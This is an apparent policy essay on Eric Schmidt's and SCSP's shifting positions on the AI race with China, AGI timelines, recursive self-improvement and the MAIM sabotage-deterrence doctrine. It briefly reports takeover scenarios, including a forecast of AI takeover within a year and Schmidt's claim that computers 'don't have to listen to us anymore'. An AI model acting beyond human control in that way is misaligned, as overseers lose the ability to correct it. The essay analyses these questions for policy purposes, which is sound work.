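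In September the argument over slowing AI development reached SCSP's live show, the President's Tech Brief, which Bajraktari presents with Martijn Rasser. Reletter's *Special Competitive Studies Project*, a directory page for SCSP's newsletter, includes the opening of an issue called *The Week Everyone Picked a Side on AI*. According to that opening, a call for slower development immediately drew the reply "then slow yourselves down," and by Thursday the loudest demands for a crackdown came from opposite ends of the political spectrum. SCSP takes no side in the excerpt. The reply is a fair challenge to any company that asks for restraint while it keeps training larger models, but it leaves open what a government should do.

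### Where the two agreed

By late October 2026, SCSP was focusing on the spread of technology. Its home page featured a new report, *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. The page also promoted the preliminary report of SCSP's robotics commission, whose theme was that American leadership in AI "must translate into the ability to build and deploy robotics at scale." A second commission covered quantum technology. None of the reports on the page had AGI in its title.

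Schmidt had been saying much the same. In August 2025 he and Xu called for wider use of existing AI, and in March 2026 they warned that China could dominate robots and other physical AI. They had also worried that Americans were less enthusiastic about AI than the Chinese were, and in September 2026 SCSP and the polling company Gallup published a survey of American attitudes.

SCSP had written about adoption before the August essay, so all this should not be read as the organization following its chair. Its AGI memo conceded in January 2025 that China was better organized for adoption. In July, Bajraktari devoted a section of his newsletter to adoption across the government, arguing that American success would depend partly on how quickly and decisively the armed forces and intelligence agencies carried out the plan's reforms. The chair and the organization probably drew on the same people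 and evidence, and their shared interest goes back at least to his 2023 essay on innovation power.

Schmidt and Xu presented AI adoption as a corrective to the industry's fixation on AGI, while SCSP treated it as another competition to win. In October, SCSP's home page still described its mission as winning "the techno-economic competition between now and 2030", the deadline it had set in 2022.

### Positions from 2022 to 2026

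In the table, a dash means that the document's main argument takes no position on the subject.

| Date | Document and signatory | Racing | Government AGI program | Deterrence | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | *Mid-Decade Challenges*, SCSP; preface by Schmidt and Bajraktari | Win by 2030 | – | – | – |
| Early 2023 | *Innovation Power*, Schmidt | First country to AGI gains a massive advantage | – | – | – |
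| September 2023 | *Generative AI*, SCSP | Lead, but avoid an arms race | Moonshots for particular uses, none to build AGI | Dialogue and enforceable consequences over AI weapons | – |
| May 2024 | *Vision for Competitiveness*, SCSP | Mobilize against rivals | Task force to write a strategy | – | Risks must not dominate the discussion |
| January 2025 | AGI memo, SCSP | Dominate AGI | Several, on the Manhattan model | Options to attack weaponized AGI | – |
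| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Compete without seeking a monopoly | Against | MAIM | Delay superintelligence through threats of sabotage; no voluntary moratorium |
| July 2025 | *Winning the AI Race*, Bajraktari | Win, with AGI as the goal | Moonshots not repeated | – | Protect security "without throttling innovation" |
| August 2025 | New York Times essay, Schmidt and Xu | Stop fixating on AGI and spread existing AI | – | – | No request to stop frontier work |
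| December 2025 | TIME essay, Schmidt | Compete "on all fronts" | – | – | – |
| October 2026 | Home page, SCSP | Win by 2030 | – | – | – |

The March 2025 paper differs from the other writing of this period, including what Schmidt wrote without Hendrycks and Wang. Writing on his own in December 2025, Schmidt wanted the United States to consolidate its advantage in frontier AI, a position consistent with Bajraktari's.

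### Why SCSP did not adopt the March paper

Authorship partly explains the gap between the paper and SCSP's position. Hendrycks was the lead author, and losing control of AI is the central concern of the center he directs. Schmidt agreed with the argument enough to sign the paper, but later that year he listed deterrence among the questions that experts had not settled. SCSP may have felt no pressure to adopt a doctrine that its chair did not consistently promote.

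Still, SCSP had drawn on his work in both its 2023 report and its 2024 strategy. Bajraktari left the deterrence paper out of the July 2025 newsletter, though it would have fit naturally there, at least in discussing data centers and export controls.

The administration's goals explain more of the difference between SCSP's position and Schmidt's than their audiences do. The administration was pursuing American dominance in AI, and a think tank that hoped to influence it would gain little by recommending that American data centers remain open to sabotage. Schmidt and Xu were addressing newspaper readers, while SCSP was addressing people who follow federal policy, but the March paper was also written for policymakers, and the Center for AI Safety urged them to act on it.

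SCSP's mission probably best explains why it agrees with Schmidt wherever his advice helps the United States compete but leaves out the parts that would require the country to hold back. Schmidt and Bajraktari called competition SCSP's organizing principle in 2022, and people outside the organization know it for that. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt and SCSP among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that the United States had to keep China from reaching AGI first. An organization built to help the United States win can easily accept advice about adoption, robots and exports, because each is a new way to compete. Deterrence through shared vulnerability would require it to support deliberately giving up an American advantage and trusting China to do the same.

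Bajraktari and Schmidt may also have disagreed. Bajraktari's insistence that AGI was "necessary" reads like a commitment, and he published it only four months after Schmidt's paper. But he did not criticize the paper, and nothing he praised in the Action Plan required the kind of government program Schmidt had opposed.

SCSP's silence on MAIM is harder to interpret than an independent institution's would be, because Schmidt both chairs and funds SCSP. Staff would have had good reason to keep any disagreement with MAIM private and every encouragement to write in support of it. The silence is therefore modest evidence that SCSP was unpersuaded or did not consider the idea useful to its work.

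## 2026: Schmidt's position as AI began to speed up AI research

By the end of 2026 Schmidt favored faster American competition, with guardrails against particular harms and continued talks with China. He did not ask developers to slow down. His longest interview of the year covered China, superintelligence and safety without discussing MAIM, and his later statements that drew coverage were about jobs, China and self-improving AI. He did not withdraw the August 2025 claim that AGI's timing was uncertain, but he revised his forecast for recursive self-improvement. In December 2025 he had expected it in about four years, and in November 2026 he reportedly said it was already happening.

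### "I want to win the AI race"

Schmidt gave a long interview in March at the Abundance Summit, a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). "I want to win the AI race," he told Diamandis, adding that the country should do whatever that took. He praised the administration for easing energy permits and asked for more highly skilled immigrants. The limit he most wanted was on chatbots that harm vulnerable teenagers. He also wanted experts in politics, history, psychology and ethics to help keep AI in line with human values. He said he was "not suggesting slowing anything down."

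Some of what Schmidt told Diamandis is hard to reconcile with his 2025 writing. He said that Chinese companies were surrounding their customers with AI while American ones focused on AGI and superintelligence, "which is fine." Seven months earlier, he and Xu had drawn the same contrast to argue that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over AGI. He made the later remark in passing to an audience of enthusiasts, so it may not reflect a considered change of mind.

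He also called AI progress "not stoppable or controllable by any government". MAIM rests on the premise that a government willing to use hacking or bombing can stop a rival's project. Both can be true, since wrecking one data center does not halt a worldwide industry. But if the industry carries on, sabotage only delays a rival, as MAIM's critics had argued.

Schmidt still expected Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI safety, though perhaps only after a disaster. He imagined the two countries' leaders meeting after a biological or nuclear attack that AI had helped to cause, which he hoped would be small. He stressed that he was not endorsing this scenario. The March 2025 paper had described a less grim route, in which the threat of sabotage would push governments into talks before such an attack.

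He described China as a competitor and "not enemy". He went a little further in October at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), he said the AI contest was not zero-sum and the two countries should cooperate through rational dialogue. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in featuring such remarks, but they fit what he had said in March.

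Schmidt now had more money at stake in the AI race. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, reported that he owned roughly 1 percent of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company went public at its $2 trillion target. He had also started a data center company. Both investments would gain from rapid building and lose from a pause. They matter more than the start-up stakes that Senator Warren complained about in 2022, because Anthropic is one of the companies whose research a rival government might want to sabotage. Still, Schmidt was urging the United States to win the technology competition well before these holdings were publicly known, so his advice can be explained without them.

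### The July letter

In July, Schmidt signed an open letter on the economics of AI (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which had published his essay on the San Francisco Consensus, organized the letter. More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

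The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They said it could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make it complement people.

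That is a broad request for preparation. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years that AI could escape human control, signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, who has dismissed that fear. Schmidt's signature therefore shows concern about jobs and institutions, but it is not evidence that he wanted slower development. He could also sign without giving up his view that AGI's timing was uncertain. Anton Korinek, the economist behind the initiative, treated uncertainty as a reason to start early, arguing that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

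### An old remark in a new setting

In September, news sites reported that Schmidt had said people should unplug AI systems they could no longer understand. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Croatian-language article that credits the Times of India, placed the remark beside a recent appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed the appeal, and a reader could easily conclude that Schmidt had too.

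The article gives no date for Schmidt's remarks, and they match his 2024 interview with Gardels almost point for point, including the prediction of recipes of a thousand steps within five years. Most likely, someone recirculated remarks from around 2024. They are therefore poor evidence of what Schmidt thought in September 2026, six months after he told Diamandis that he did not want to slow anything down.

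### Five to ten years

In October Schmidt spoke to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Much of the conversation was about companies. Schmidt guessed that a business with 10,000 employees had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", because AI could take over the work of coordinating everyone else.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, also covers AGI. Schmidt said one remaining barrier was that AI could not produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data. A model given all the mathematics published up to 1902, he said, would not discover general relativity. But he added that in the previous month alone AI had solved ten advanced mathematical problems long considered unsolvable. According to the summary, "experts" forecast that AGI would arrive in five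 to ten years, but it is unclear whether Schmidt agreed.

A range from 2031 to 2036 still leaves the timing uncertain, but it is more specific than the August 2025 essay, which gave no range. One of that essay's reasons for doubt had also weakened. Schmidt and Xu had reported a concern that progress from larger models might falter, but in March Schmidt told Diamandis that he kept asking friends when the curve would slow down, and said, "We've not seen it yet."

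Other forecasters were shortening their AGI timelines faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people doing so in November after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also counted many skeptics, so the timing of AGI remained in dispute. But a government that took Christiano's forecast seriously would have almost no time to arrange the inspections Schmidt and his co-authors wanted.

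### "Occurring now, this month"

Schmidt's statements about recursive self-improvement changed the most. In March 2026, three months after his four-year estimate and after a week of reviewing research on the subject, he told Diamandis that it was "not happening yet." He said that scientists disagreed about the right approach and that laboratory tests worked only in limited cases that amounted to demonstrations. With real recursive self-improvement, he said, a person should be able to tell a system to start, learn everything and report what it had discovered, but "that query doesn't work yet."

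On November 29 an X user posted a clip in which Schmidt reportedly said that the gains from recursive self-improvement were "so shocking, I can't keep up with it" and that "It's occurring now, this month." Mark (2026) reposted the caption on an investment blog in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, but didn't say where or when Schmidt spoke, and the quotation breaks off partway through his next thought.

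If he meant what he had meant in March, his December estimate was about three years too late, but he may have been speaking more loosely. At an earlier SCSP event, according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*, he had already said that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and "don't have to listen to us anymore". The November caption does not indicate whether a system could now pass the test he set in March.

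Others' definitions of the term varied just as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". This is close to the intelligence recursion of the March 2025 paper. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) allowed for minimal human guidance, and reported in August that the industry had not reached even that point because people still chose the research goals. In its loosest sense, the term covers any AI that helps improve a later version, which describes ordinary work at AI companies in 2026.

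Schmidt had once treated self-improvement as the point at which to consider stopping. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eric Schmidt on recursive self improvement*, quotes him from an earlier Harvard talk: "As long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay." By that rule, when he believed in November 2026 that self-improvement was under way, he should at least have asked whether to unplug any systems, but his quoted remarks don't raise that question. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* reports that in an Axios interview earlier that month, he complained that the industry talked about AI's negatives and neglected its benefits.

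### Automated research seen from outside

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumed that AI could take over AI research and turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Events in 2026 partly supported this. Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reported that in May the company credited its model Claude with 80 percent of its merged code. Both figures came from Anthropic.

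People still chose the research goals, so this was not an intelligence recursion. But AI's share of the work could reach a dangerous level before officials in a foreign government agreed on what they were seeing. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of the speed of research. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

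In an assessment that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, Salvaggio recounted. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty.

That is well short of the March 2025 paper's tenfold speedup, which would turn a seven-month head start into a lead of more than five years. Doubling the pace would turn the same head start into a lead of only seven months. A rival so had much less reason to attack in 2026 than the paper's scenario suggests, provided it knew the true speedup and believed that the pace would not soon rise.

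Public statements about the industry show how hard that would be. In August, according to Axios, no company had achieved full recursive self-improvement. Yet by the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting recursive self-improvement for his company's better models and faster releases. Faridi (2026) summarized his comments, made to the Financial Times, in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*.

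The two accounts can be reconciled, because Faridi defines recursive self-improvement loosely, as techniques that let AI contribute to later versions of itself. AI could contribute substantially while people still chose the goals. Something may also have changed between August and November. But an analyst in Beijing relying on the August account would report that no recursion was under way, while one relying on the November comments might report that it had begun. Arnold had warned in 2025 that governments would misjudge each other's progress. Here a company's chief had discussed the work in public, and outsiders still could not tell from his comments how close it was to the line.

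Better access would help, and METR's work is somewhat encouraging. As an outside evaluator, METR saw confidential evidence and published a conclusion, much as inspectors would under the agreements envisaged in *Superintelligence Strategy*. However, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from the published version because it might help competitors, so a foreign government would have to trust an American evaluator's conclusion without seeing the grounds for it. Companies generally remained guarded, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, treated even a partial look at their work on self-improving AI as rare.

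### Six months behind despite chip controls

Deterrence between two powers also presupposes that they are close rivals, and Schmidt considered the United States and China close rivals throughout 2026. He told the economist Alan Blinder that China was half a year behind despite American export controls, as ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* reported on July 1. He gave the same figure in October. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser. At the forum it covered, Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, also described a tight race, while Sullivan cautioned that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety.

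According to China Daily, Schmidt said that the gap had been one to two years a year or two earlier, and that it had since narrowed sharply to six months. But he and Xu had already called the gap very small in May 2025.

The United States was further ahead in hardware. Chan had told a House committee in April that the country would have a decisive advantage if compute alone settled the race. Schmidt told Diamandis that Chinese developers had built their open models despite American limits on chips, which he took as a sign of "how clever they are." He added that China relied less on central computing and more on edge computing, which runs AI on or near the devices people use. His 2025 claim that AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips, fits the United States better than China, where export controls had made the best chips hard to get.

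The gap between models is small partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. InternetUA lists distillation among the methods Chinese companies use to keep up.

A strategy that depends on recognizing a dangerous project would be harder for Washington to carry out than for Beijing. Schmidt told Diamandis that the standard American data center now under construction is about half a mile long. Beijing would therefore know where to look and what to threaten. If Washington judged Chinese developers by their data centers, it would expect them to be much further behind than they are, and it could miss a project that relied on clever methods or borrowed answers.

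A recursion could also make the hardware gap matter more. Schmidt told Diamandis that a company could run as many AI researchers as its electricity allowed, perhaps a million. With chips as the constraint, the country with more of them could run more researchers, and it could keep the results to itself so that nobody could distill them. The six-month lead might then grow quickly. By the logic of MAIM, China would have more reason to sabotage an American project than the United States would have to sabotage a Chinese one, making the standoff less mutual than the name implies.

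The time needed to develop a model makes this worse. Schmidt told Tangen that building a leading model takes about six months and testing it another two. A government that learns of a model only when it is released therefore learns of it about eight months after work began, which is longer than the whole lead he described. Deterrence requires earlier warning, either from inside the project or from its power and chip use.

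### Chinese models abroad

In his 2025 essays, Schmidt also predicted that free Chinese models would win users around the world. In October 2026 he told the Masters of Scale summit that most countries would end up using them, and pointed to China's advantages in cost and speed of deployment. According to InternetUA's summary of his talk with Tangen, free models may be the only way for poorer countries to get modern AI, which could let China dominate that market. Some American companies had also chosen Chinese models, including Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built on a Chinese base model.

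Two well-known companies do not show how common the practice was, but their choices support Schmidt's point about the appeal of open models. They fit less well with his picture of Americans as slow adopters, because both companies were adopting AI readily and did not insist that it be American.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that trade could give the rivals more to lose from conflict. Free models do little to make the rivals depend on each other, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever happens between the two governments.

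Wide adoption also makes a dangerous project harder to identify. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so AI research could be under way in a growing number of places, and neither government has a list of them. Most pose no threat because they use AI for ordinary work such as customer service. But a large data center that serves millions of customers can also run thousands of AI researchers on the same chips, and the building and its power use would look much the same from outside. The more successfully a country follows Schmidt's advice to spread AI through its economy, the more ordinary computing its rival has to rule out before it can find the project worth threatening.
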